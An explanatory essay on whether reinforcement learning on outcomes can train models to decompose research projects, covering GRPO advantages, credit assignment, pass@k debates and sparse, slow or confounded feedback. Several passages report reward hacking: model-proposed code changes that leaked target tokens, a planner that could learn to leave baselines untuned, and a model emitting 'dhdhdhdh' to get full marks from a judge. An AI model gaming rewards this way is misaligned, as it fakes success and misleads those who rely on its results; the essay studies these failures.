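# Can the skill of breaking down research projects be trained by reinforcement learning on outcomes?

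## What it means to decompose a research project and to train on outcomes

Decomposing a research project means splitting it into subtasks that different people or AI models can carry out, and deciding their order, budgets, success criteria and hand-overs. In reinforcement learning on outcomes, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score for how it ended, and the training algorithm makes the better attempts more likely. This method has greatly improved language models at mathematics and programming, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026). Whether it can also teach a model to decompose research is an open question.

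The answer matters because AI models already do a large share of research work once someone has told them what to do. According to OpenAI's own figure, reported by Fortune (2026) in September, AI agents (models that use tools in a loop) contribute 3.1 workdays of effort to its research organization for every workday of human labor. OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", but it defined this as a system for well-defined research work, which someone still has to define. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI developer Anthropic, says that today's agents can delegate hours of work to other agents, and describes agents that build and train models themselves as a possible future development. A model that could decompose projects well could run them without needing someone else to define the tasks.

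### What a decomposition contains

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, describes decomposition as designing a graph of subtasks. The planner (the model that decides the subtasks and hands them out) works out which subtasks can run in parallel and which must wait for another's result. It also sets resource limits for each subtask and needs a way to verify the results. If a subtask's output would be too subjective or require too many resources to check, the planner should keep splitting that subtask until the pieces are small enough to test. In *DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026), the planner explicitly writes a research plan as a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows show the dependencies between subtasks and never form a loop.

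Each worker (the model or person that carries out a subtask) also needs a usable brief. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* says a brief should include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The company's engineers arrived at this list through failures. When the planner gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one worker studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Early versions also launched 50 workers for simple queries, so the engineers instructed the planner to use one worker with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact and more than ten workers for complex research. Teaching slides from UT Austin add a rule for when to stop. In their sample brief, the worker has to find out why a PDF is stale and stop after one falsifiable cause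 or 12 minutes.

Plans also go wrong partway through. Tomašev and colleagues list events that should make a planner reconsider, such as a worker overrunning its budget, an intermediate result failing a check, or a client changing the objective. How often to replan is less settled. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes one experiment on well-defined data tasks that compared replanning at every step with making a full plan and revising it only on demand. Revising on demand was as accurate and used a half to a third of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). Research is less predictable than those tasks, so a research plan should mark in advance the points at which a result could change it or end the project.

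Decomposition in this sense means taking a research question as given and deciding how to get it answered. This is different from having an idea, such as "weaken the weight decay toward the end of training", which doesn't specify how to find out whether it works. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model proposes ideas and a separate automated system writes the code and runs the experiments, and it lists experiment planning as another part of research. The model that proposes ideas has no project to split up, because the baseline code, the data and the test are all fixed beforehand. Choosing which problem to study and carrying out a subtask, such as writing a training script, are also different skills from decomposition.

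### An example: should the lab switch optimizers?

Suppose a lab is about to start an expensive training run, and someone proposes a new optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors during training into changes to its weights. The new optimizer supposedly reaches the same quality as AdamW, which has been the standard for years, with less computation. The lab has to decide whether to use it, but can't try both at full size without paying for the large run twice.

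In Plan A, the lab tunes the learning rate and other settings equally thoroughly for both optimizers. It then compares them at the end of training at three model sizes and decides from the trend. In Plan B, the lab tunes only the new optimizer, leaves the old one on whatever settings it had, compares them once and reports a win. Plan B takes less compute and time, and its result looks more exciting, but the result is false or at least badly inflated.

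This mistake is common in real research. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) took a widely copied AdamW recipe and changed only the learning rate. This made training a model of 100 million parameters up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many new optimizers were supposed to bring. Compared with a properly tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were about 1.4 times as fast at 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. So the equal tuning in plan A removes a false gain, and the three sizes show how the real gain changes as models grow. Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse late in a run, so a planner that tells its workers to stop early to save money may pick the wrong optimizer.

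In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) ran something very close to both plans on a variant of Muon, one of the newer optimizers. When the variant and its baseline shared the same settings, the variant appeared to reduce the computing needed by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned each method separately, the factor was 1.03. The share of the apparent gain that remained after tuning rose from about 10% at the smallest model size to 21% at the largest. That trend is tentative because the models were tiny (1.9 to 15 million active parameters) and only the smallest size had repeated runs.

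Plan A can also end in "yes". *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes another Muon variant that kept a 20–30% speedup over AdamW on models of 1.2 billion parameters, with a gap that widened in longer training runs. The answer can depend on how the plan measures "better". In the experiments of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won every main comparison in which both optimizers saw the same amount of data, but AdamW won on language models when the measure was training time. A planner that asks its workers which optimizer is better therefore needs to specify the measure.

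### Rollout, reward, update

Reinforcement learning for a language model repeats three steps. The first is the rollout, one complete attempt at the task. For a planner facing the optimizer question, a rollout would contain the plan, the briefs to the workers, whatever the planner writes as their results come in, and the final recommendation. The second is the reward, a number that scores the rollout. The third is the update, in which the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make some of the rollout's tokens more likely in the same context and others less likely.

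What the update needs to know is whether a rollout was better or worse than expected. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to supply that expectation. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the second model. It has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. Each rollout $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets an "advantage":

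$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

Say the lab knows from an earlier large run whether a certain optimizer really helped, and uses that case for training. The planner makes four attempts. One follows plan A and gives the right recommendation, for a reward of 1. The other three follow something like plan B, get it wrong and receive 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is

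$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.433$$

so the winner's advantage is 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each loser's is −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. (Code that divides by three instead of four under the root gives 1.5 and −0.5. Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation and give 0.75 and −0.25.) As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the advantage is entirely about how an attempt compares with its peers on the same task. If all four attempts had failed, none would stand out and the model would learn nothing from them.

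GRPO then applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. *DRACO* (2026), a paper on finer credit assignment, describes the effect: a positive advantage makes a token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it unchanged. In the winning rollout, the planner's decision to tune AdamW as carefully as its rival gets 1.73, and so does its correction of a typo in a file name. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that this holds for any rollout with a reward only at the end, so filler gets as much reinforcement as the step that decided the result. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, gives the opposite example of correct early reasoning that is penalized because a later tool call spoiled the answer. Likewise, if a planner writes plan A and a worker's bug then ruins one of the comparisons, every word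 of a good plan may get −0.58.

Given enough attempts, GRPO can separate the plan from the typo. If all four rollouts had fixed the same typo, the pushes on that fix would be 1.73 once and −0.58 three times, which add up to zero. The decision to tune AdamW appears only in the winner and keeps its full 1.73. Over many groups, steps that make no difference appear in both winners and losers, so their pushes roughly cancel, while the steps that matter keep gaining. The problem is that this takes many groups. Working out which decisions deserve the credit is called credit assignment. Zhang judges that uniform credit works reasonably well for a single answer of a few thousand tokens but breaks down in attempts that run to 10 or 100 turns and hundreds of thousands of tokens.

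### What the reward measures

The rewards in the example are outcome rewards, because each depends only on how the whole attempt ended. An intermediate reward scores something earlier, such as a finished subtask or the plan itself. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of GRPO that scores each step of a solution. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later ones, so an error in the first step doesn't count against the last. This helps less with a plan, because the plan comes first and its advantage still includes the scores of every later step, so someone has to score the plan itself to learn whether it was good.

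Rewards for outcomes and rewards for earlier steps can each be checkable or judged. A program can check a proof or the answer to a sum, but Tomašev and colleagues expect verification of open-ended research to be expensive and labor-intensive. To evaluate free-form research reports, which rarely have a single correct answer, Anthropic's engineers used a language model as a judge, with a rubric listing criteria such as whether the cited sources support the claims. In the optimizer case, the quality of the finished large model is a checkable outcome, and the quality of the final report is a judged one. Before the result is known, a script could check that both optimizers got the same number of tuning runs, or a judge could grade whether the comparison in the plan looks fair.

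A model can raise any such score without doing what the score was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Si and colleagues ran into this while building their system, which rewarded ideas for making a small language model better at predicting text. Several times, a proposed change to the model's architecture let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict, and they had to rewrite the test to prevent this. Plan B would earn a high score from a poorly chosen reward without any such leak. If the score were the speedup that the planner reports, 1.52 would beat 1.03, and training would teach the planner to leave the baseline untuned. Rewarding the right decision avoids this, but except in past cases, the lab learns which decision was right only after the large run, if at all.

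One view is that planning a research project is just another long task, and that models will learn it through reinforcement learning on outcomes, as they learned mathematics and programming. The opposing view is that the results of research projects are too rare, too late and too dependent on other causes for a model to learn from them which of its planning decisions were good.

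## The argument that planning will be learned like any other long task

The argument for this view has four premises:

1. A plan is part of the rollout, so an outcome reward reaches it.
2. Outcome training has already produced planning behavior that nobody rewarded directly.
3. Developers can create many research tasks with usable rewards, and can make them longer over time.
4. What a model learns on these tasks carries over to real projects.

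Results from mathematics, programming and games are enough to test the first two. Testing the third and fourth requires experiments with research tasks and with planners, which come later.

### Who makes the argument

The most explicit versions of this argument come from Mechanize, which builds and sells reinforcement learning environments to the leading AI labs and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, its founders Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) accept that reinforcement learning currently produces models that do well on the tasks they trained on but generalize poorly. "We think this is essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem," they write. Training on huge amounts of varied text gave language models general abilities, and the founders expect richer and more varied environments to do the same for agents.

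In a second essay, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate how much training this would take. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 practiced on about 600,000 math problems, which is roughly six years of human work at five minutes each. If labs used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), they would need tasks amounting to about 10,000 years of human work. The essay proposes "replication training" as the source of these tasks: a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write one that behaves identically. Software is plentiful and a computer can compare the two programs, so this is a serious proposal for premise 3. Barnett and his coauthors are much more cautious about premise 4, conceding that models trained this way "won't necessarily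 be competent at high-level management and agentic planning" outside narrow software domains.

Others have come to this view because of what models can already do. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* (2026) is by a former doubter persuaded by Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By the blogger's account, Anthropic took real research sessions, found moments where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude for the next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.7's step to the human's 50% of the time and Claude Mythos's step 60% of the time. The blogger concludes that human taste is no longer better, but that doesn't follow, because Anthropic picked moments when the human was already known to have gone wrong. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative, but it doesn't show which part of the training caused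 it.

There is also an arithmetical reason to expect rapid progress on long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and a single mistake ruins the task. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that the number of steps at which it still succeeds half the time is then

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.5% it is about 138 steps, so an improvement of half a percentage point doubles the length of the task. But Sinha and colleagues wanted to measure execution alone, so they gave the models the plan. Each model only had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running sum, which GPT-5 managed for over 2,100 steps. A model can therefore complete longer tasks without getting better at deciding what the steps should be, so the growing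 length of tasks that AI can finish is weak evidence about planning.

### Reward reaches a plan only if the model wrote it

Premise 1 is true almost by construction, because GRPO reinforces every token of a successful attempt, including the plan.

*Reinforcement Learning, Agency and Taste* (2026), an essay by an Anthropic research fellow with help from Claude, uses this fact to explain why reinforcement learning did not slow down as tasks got longer. Many people had expected it to, because the reward would come ever later than the actions that earned it. The essay argues that when an attempt succeeds, "the gradient flows through the entire trace", so training also improves how the model sets up its own work, such as which framing it chooses and which intermediate results it develops further.

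The same essay concludes from this that training shapes only the decisions the model itself made in the rewarded attempts. It compares this to an experiment by Held and Hein in which one kitten walked around a chamber while another rode in a gondola and saw the same views. Only the kitten that walked developed normal coordination. In the same way, "a child handed a project to execute learns only to execute."

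This matters for premise 3 because many training tasks come with part of the planning already done. In replication training, the specification sets the objective and the test of success, and the model decides only how to meet them. Erdil and colleagues also noted in May 2025 that most environments at the time didn't support multi-agent orchestration. A model in such an environment has no other agents to delegate to, so it never writes briefs for them and can't be rewarded for writing them well.

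The essay only partly supports the optimists. It defines taste as the ability to judge whether long, uncertain projects will succeed, and argues that a model trained for the longest phase on predicting other people's text is a poor starting point for developing it. In the author's view, subsequent reinforcement learning improves what the model already has but can't give it radically new points of view.

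### Planning that nobody rewarded

The best-known evidence for premise 2 comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025). The paper describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly after pre-training. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and the response followed the required format. DeepSeek deliberately put no conditions on the reasoning itself. During training, accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The solutions also became much longer, and the model began to check its own work and try alternative approaches. In one solution, it breaks off its algebra with "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation.

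Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tried to measure planning separately from execution. They collected phrases that recur across many different solutions, such as "let's try a different approach", and counted these as planning and all other text as execution. In several models, training first made the calculations reliable. After that, the planning phrases became more varied as accuracy and solution length increased, while the calculations that followed a given phrase became no more varied. Stronger models largely skipped the first phase. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the models were getting better at planning itself. Their measure supports only the weaker claim that planning phrases became more varied as accuracy rose. More varied phrases don't necessarily mean better plans, and changing approach in the middle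 of a proof is very different from assigning work with a budget and a stopping rule.

The number puzzle Countdown comes closer to decomposition. The player combines a few given numbers to reach a target. To make 16 from 3, 5, 4 and 2, the player can write (3 + 5) × (4 − 2), which splits the problem into two independent subtasks and a step that joins them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tracked the structure of a model's solutions during reinforcement learning. The model learned to reuse subtasks in structures absent from its training and in puzzles with more numbers. It mastered balanced splits like the one above before long chains, and stayed unreliable on chains of the form a − (b ÷ (c + d)), where the outermost step depends on everything nested to its right.

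Outcome training produces planning, at least within a single solution, but researchers disagree about where that planning comes from. Wang, Xu and colleagues themselves say that the models' strategies came from the human-written solutions in the pre-training data.

### Does training create ability or sharpen it?

If the strategies were there all along, outcome training may only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If $c$ out of $n$ recorded attempts succeeded, the estimate is

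$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the record are all failures. In the optimizer example, one of the planner's four attempts was right. Its pass@1 is therefore 25%, and its pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

Training can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of questions it can plan for. Suppose a model faces two research questions and writes a sound plan for each in 2% of its attempts. After training, it writes a sound plan for the first question 60% of the time and never for the second. Average pass@1 has risen from 2% to 30%. But with 256 attempts, the original model would have had about a 99% chance of finding a sound plan for each question (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶), while the trained model can find one only for the first.

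Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their base models (the same models before reinforcement learning) caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. Over one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. Six training algorithms gave much the same result.

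With hundreds of attempts, a base model could get some answers right by guessing. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in one benchmark, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25. They also found that the base model was already likely to write the trained models' solutions, although they checked this on only two problems.

This is a serious problem for training a planner if the base model almost never writes a good plan for a certain kind of project. Otherwise it is less serious than it sounds. One good plan among 256 is useful only if someone can tell which one it is, and in research that can mean running the projects, which a lab can't do 256 times. If a model writes a good plan in one attempt out of fifty, and training makes it do so most of the time, the lab has gained a skill it previously lacked in practice.

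### Replies to the objection

Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training, or training over many turns of interaction with an environment, might break the pattern. Several groups have since tried to show that training can add ability. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports gains ranging from 13.9% in coding to 54.8% on logic puzzles after prolonged training of a small model on varied tasks. These gains are large, but sharpening alone can raise average scores.

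*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger case. The researchers made up a programming language for a puzzle game, so no solution could have been in the pre-training data, and chose a family of puzzles that their model failed in all of 128 attempts. Training with pass/fail rewards alone achieved nothing, because there was no successful attempt to learn from. So they first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to pass/fail. For about 450 more steps the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles, but then it suddenly found the strategy, and by the end of training it solved all of them. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can create an ability. But it counts against relying on outcome rewards alone, since the model needed partial credit to get started.

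Help from a stronger model can play the same role. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied ordinary GRPO. Three such rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary outcome training lowered it by 0.5 points. But some of the new ability may have come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions widens what a model can do.

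Trained models still have difficulty with new kinds of strategy. Those trained by Sun and colleagues handled harder puzzles and new combinations of familiar skills, but did poorly when a problem required a qualitatively different approach. On the mathematics benchmark *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings after training.

### Planning as finding a path

A theoretical analysis helps explain why both sides have evidence. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as finding a path through a graph, where each node is a state, each arrow is an allowed move, and a plan is a route from a start to a target. In Blocksworld, a classic planning test, the states are arrangements of colored blocks and each move repositions one block. The model trains on example routes for some pairs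 of start and target, and then has to find routes for pairs that were not in the examples.

The analysis begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the example routes. At its optimum, the model chooses each next node exactly as often as that node comes next in the examples with the same current node and target. It never combines a known route from A to B with one from B to C.

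Policy gradient is the family of methods that includes GRPO. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, each policy-gradient update is the same as imitating the model's own successful attempts. The whole advantage over ordinary imitation comes from exploration. The model finds valid paths that weren't in the examples, learns from them, and then explores from a better starting point. This fits the experiments on both sides. An update can only reinforce what the model has just tried, as the skeptics say, but the range of what it tries can shift over many updates.

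The first pitfall is diversity collapse. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that the variety of a model's routes is expected to keep shrinking even after every training answer is correct. In their experiments the model ended up with a single route for each pair, and accuracy on new pairs fell as training went on. (Some experiments on generating research ideas ran into the same problem.)

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model, and it has a price. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, any next step $k$ that the trained model still uses ends up with probability

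$$q(k) \propto q_{\text{base}}(k)\, e^{p(k)/\lambda}$$

where $q_{\text{base}}(k)$ is the base model's probability for that step and $p(k)$ is the chance that it belongs to a valid path. Say the base model gives 1% to the only good first step and 99% to a dead end. With $\lambda$ = 0.1 the good step rises to over 99%, but with $\lambda$ = 0.5 it reaches only about 7%. A strong penalty preserves variety and also preserves the base model's bad habits.

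The second pitfall concerns Q-learning, a different method that estimates the value of each possible next step. With outcome rewards alone, its estimates became the same for almost every step, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the researchers also penalized each illegal move, it learned the graph and kept its outputs varied. Research has no comparable list of legal moves, and its steps take substantial resources and have uncertain results. The theorems therefore cover an easy case and are little help in estimating how many attempts a research planner would need.

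### Which decisions improve

Agents that act over many turns are closer to planners than models that write a single answer. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding the nationality of a certain film's director. Given 64 attempts, the trained model solved 81 out of 100 of these questions and the base model 77. The trained model solved five that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. Training mostly improved how the model used the information it had found, rather than how it chose the next search, which is the part that resembles planning.

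*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives broader evidence of new ability. On four interactive benchmarks, the trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew, unlike the models in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But when Zhu and colleagues compared the next actions of both versions of a model in the same situation, the trained version did better in only 46.8% of cases in a coding task and 42.8% in FrozenLake, a grid game. The trained version was slightly worse than the base model early in an attempt.

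The gains came from recovering after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained model made the better next move about two thirds of the time. It then succeeded in 51.3% of the FrozenLake games, compared with 38.6% for the base model. When few turns were available, its overall advantage shrank, and sometimes the base model did better.

This is the most troubling result for premise 1. The reward reached the early decisions but didn't improve them, perhaps because a model that can repair its mistakes loses little by making them. Replanning is part of decomposition, so better recovery is a gain. But errors are visible in the coding task and the game, while those in a research plan are often hidden. Plan B in the optimizer example returns an impressive speedup and no error message, so nothing prompts the model to recover. The models were small, and moves in a grid differ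 from research plans, but anyone training a planner should check the quality of the first plan separately from the final score.

Exact scores for each move largely fixed the problem in FrozenLake, but nobody has such scores for research. He, Li and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that training the parts of planning on small, easily checked exercises would be enough instead. Their paper, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compares models trained on single operations on a data structure, such as inserting one item, with models trained on whole sequences of operations. Practice on single operations barely helped with sequences, while practice on sequences also improved the single operations. The difference was largest in tasks that branch and later merge, as research projects do when workers run in parallel. On larger versions of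 these tasks, models trained on single operations fell to nearly zero, and even those trained on whole sequences got much worse as the problems grew.

Training models to combine skills can work well. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of math problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A model with 30 billion parameters trained this way reached 78.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 58.5% under ordinary reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning built new complex skills only in models that already had the component skills. The likely way to train a planner is therefore to teach the component skills first and then reward whole projects, which have the slowest and most expensive outcomes.

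## The argument that feedback on research plans is sparse, slow and confounded

Rewarding whole projects is hard for three reasons. Feedback on a plan is sparse if nearly all attempts end the same way, usually in failure, so comparing them reveals little. It is slow if the result arrives long after the decisions behind it. It is confounded if the result depends heavily on things other than the plan, such as a bug in a worker's code.

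Each problem can occur without the others. A very hard math problem gives sparse feedback, but the result comes within minutes and depends only on what the model wrote. A year-long crop trial gives slow feedback, even if half of the new varieties do well. A hand of poker is over in minutes and always has a winner, but luck confounds the result, so good players lose many hands. Research projects can have all three problems at once. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) makes a similar point about biology, where AI systems have to learn from "sparse, delayed, and noisy feedback", whereas checking a candidate solution in mathematics often takes almost no effort.

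### Sparse feedback

Say a planner answers a research question correctly in 1% of its attempts, and GRPO has it try eight times. The probability that all eight attempts in the group fail is 0.99⁸, or 92%. The model learns nothing from such a group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, calls this GRPO's "one blind spot". The system for training coding agents in *FlashNext-RL* (2026) discards these groups. A lab that did the same with the planner would have to run about 13 groups, or 104 attempts, to get one it could use.

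Another way to measure the problem is in bits. One bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, a pass/fail result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, which is only about 0.08 for $p$ = 1%.

| Success rate | Chance that all eight attempts score the same | Bits per result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 43% | 0.47 |
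| 1% | 92% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 0.01 |

Tasks that are too easy are just as bad: a planner that succeeds 99% of the time also gets 0.08 bits per result.

The best-known complaint about this comes from Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee. In an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he compared reinforcement learning to "sucking supervision through a straw" because the model does a lot of work and gets a single number as feedback. In his example, a model makes 100 attempts at a math problem, three reach the right answer, and training reinforces even the wrong turns in those three. Karpathy called the method terrible but said everything before it was much worse.

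Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) quantifies the same concern. It estimates that a model in pre-training can learn up to 16 bits from each token at first and about 3 bits later on, while a pass/fail reward gives at most one bit for a whole attempt. Attempts at hard math problems took more than 10,000 tokens at the time, and Ord guessed that attempts at software tasks that take a person an hour and a half took a million. Such tasks therefore provide roughly a millionth as much information per unit of computing as pre-training. For a month-long project, the model would get at most one bit for the whole month's work.

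Ord presents these numbers as upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less in either kind of training. He also concedes that some bits are more valuable than others. Knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

How many bits a planner needs depends on what it can already do. If pre-training has given it a thousand ways to plan a project and it only has to find the best one, the choice takes about ten bits (log₂ 1000). At 0.08 bits per attempt, 125 attempts could in theory be enough. Real training is far less efficient, but the calculation shows why so little information per attempt can still improve a skill that the base model already uses occasionally. Learning a new skill from nothing would take many more bits. Ord guesses that outcome training makes models very good at the tasks they practice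 and adds little elsewhere. If so, that would limit how much it helps planners, since research projects vary so much.

Ord's companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, examines benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models. It finds that developers typically needed 10,000 times more computing for reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more computing when running the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this ratio are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The ratio is also an average over benchmarks with checkable answers, so it provides little evidence about planners either way.

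Developers know more ways around sparse feedback than around the other two problems. One is to give graded scores instead of marking answers right or wrong. In the optimizer example, the lab could score a recommendation by how much computing it saved. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) reports a large gain from better grading of research reports. Its model needed 140 updates to match the average score that an earlier agent, DR Tulu, had reached after 1,900, and training cost about $1,700 instead of more than $30,000. The two agents practiced on different questions, so the grading may not explain the whole gain.

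Graded scores have two weaknesses. The first is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can magnify tiny differences. If four attempts score 0.701, 0.702, 0.703 and 0.704, their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as if the scores had been 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. When such tiny differences are due to luck, graded scores turn sparse feedback into confounded feedback, because the model gets a strong push in a random direction where a pass/fail score would have given it none.

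The second weakness is that a person or a model has to do the grading. Karpathy recalled a training run in which a language model graded math solutions and the scores suddenly became perfect. The solutions started out normally and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string that happened to make the judge give full marks. He expected training against such a judge to work for 10 or 20 steps but not for 100 or 1,000. That was too pessimistic, since rl-research's *DR Tulu-8B* page lists versions of the first DR Tulu, which also learned from a judge's grades, released after 1,000, 1,900 and 4,000 steps. Its developers kept revising the rubrics during training, which makes it harder for a model to exploit any one of them.

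The other remedy is to choose tasks of the right difficulty. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions by searching a stored copy of part of the web. Before each stage of training, the model tried every question eight times, and the researchers kept only those it got right between one and seven times. Its score on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, stalled at 64.7%, then rose to 68.3% after the researchers moved on to harder questions.

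The length of attempts can grow in the same way. *Long-MDR* (2026) first gives a research agent a small budget of tool calls and later expands it to 75 turns. Early in training, an agent with a large budget tends to lose its way and then produce a long tail of useless actions. In one comparison, a model that had all 75 turns from the start did no better at first than one with 25, and then got worse. (Both of those runs relied on feedback from a teacher model, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about outcome rewards.)

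A research planner could likewise start with optimizer comparisons on models that train in minutes. But sorting real projects by difficulty would take a lot of time and resources. Qu and colleagues attempted a question eight times to find out whether it was worth using, and few labs could run a three-month project eight times for that purpose.

### Slow feedback

Each round of GRPO needs new attempts by the updated model. If the rounds must run one after another, training takes at least the duration of one attempt multiplied by the number of updates.

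The run by Qu and colleagues took more than 700 updates. 700 updates take 29 days if each attempt lasts an hour, and 175 years if each attempt is a three-month research project. At three months per attempt, DR Tulu's 4,000 updates would take 1,000 years, and the 140 that were enough in *DEEPRUBRIC* would take 35.

One hour is a realistic figure for today's agents, if a little high. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), 200 GRPO updates for a research agent took 75 hours, or about 22 minutes each, and the coding agents in *FlashNext-RL* also needed about 22 minutes per round. *VSearcher* (2026) let a single attempt run for up to two and a half hours. Outcome training is practical at this scale, but becomes a problem when attempts take weeks.

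Running more projects in parallel makes each update more reliable but doesn't make updates more frequent. If a lab runs a thousand three-month projects at once, they all finish after three months and contribute to the same update. The next update needs plans written by the updated model, and those plans take another three months to test. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) measured this on a small scale and found that the time to generate a batch of attempts was within seconds of the time for the longest attempt alone. Parallel projects also cost money. With at least 128 attempts per update, as in the run by Qu and colleagues, 700 updates would take some 90,000 projects.

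Labs reduce the problem by letting the rounds overlap. If training waits for every attempt in a batch, expensive processors sit idle until the slowest attempt finishes. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by generating attempts and updating the model at the same time. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), a long attempt can pause while the weights change, then continue with the new weights.

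In research, a lab could start a new batch of three-month projects every day and, once the first batch is done, make one update a day. The 700 updates would then take 790 days, or a little over two years, instead of 175 years. But each result would be about a plan that the model wrote 90 updates earlier. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) calls this gap staleness and limits it in training, because the model that learns from an attempt may by then differ a lot from the one that made it. The model would also have time for only about eight full cycles of learning something, using it in a new plan and finding out how that plan did.

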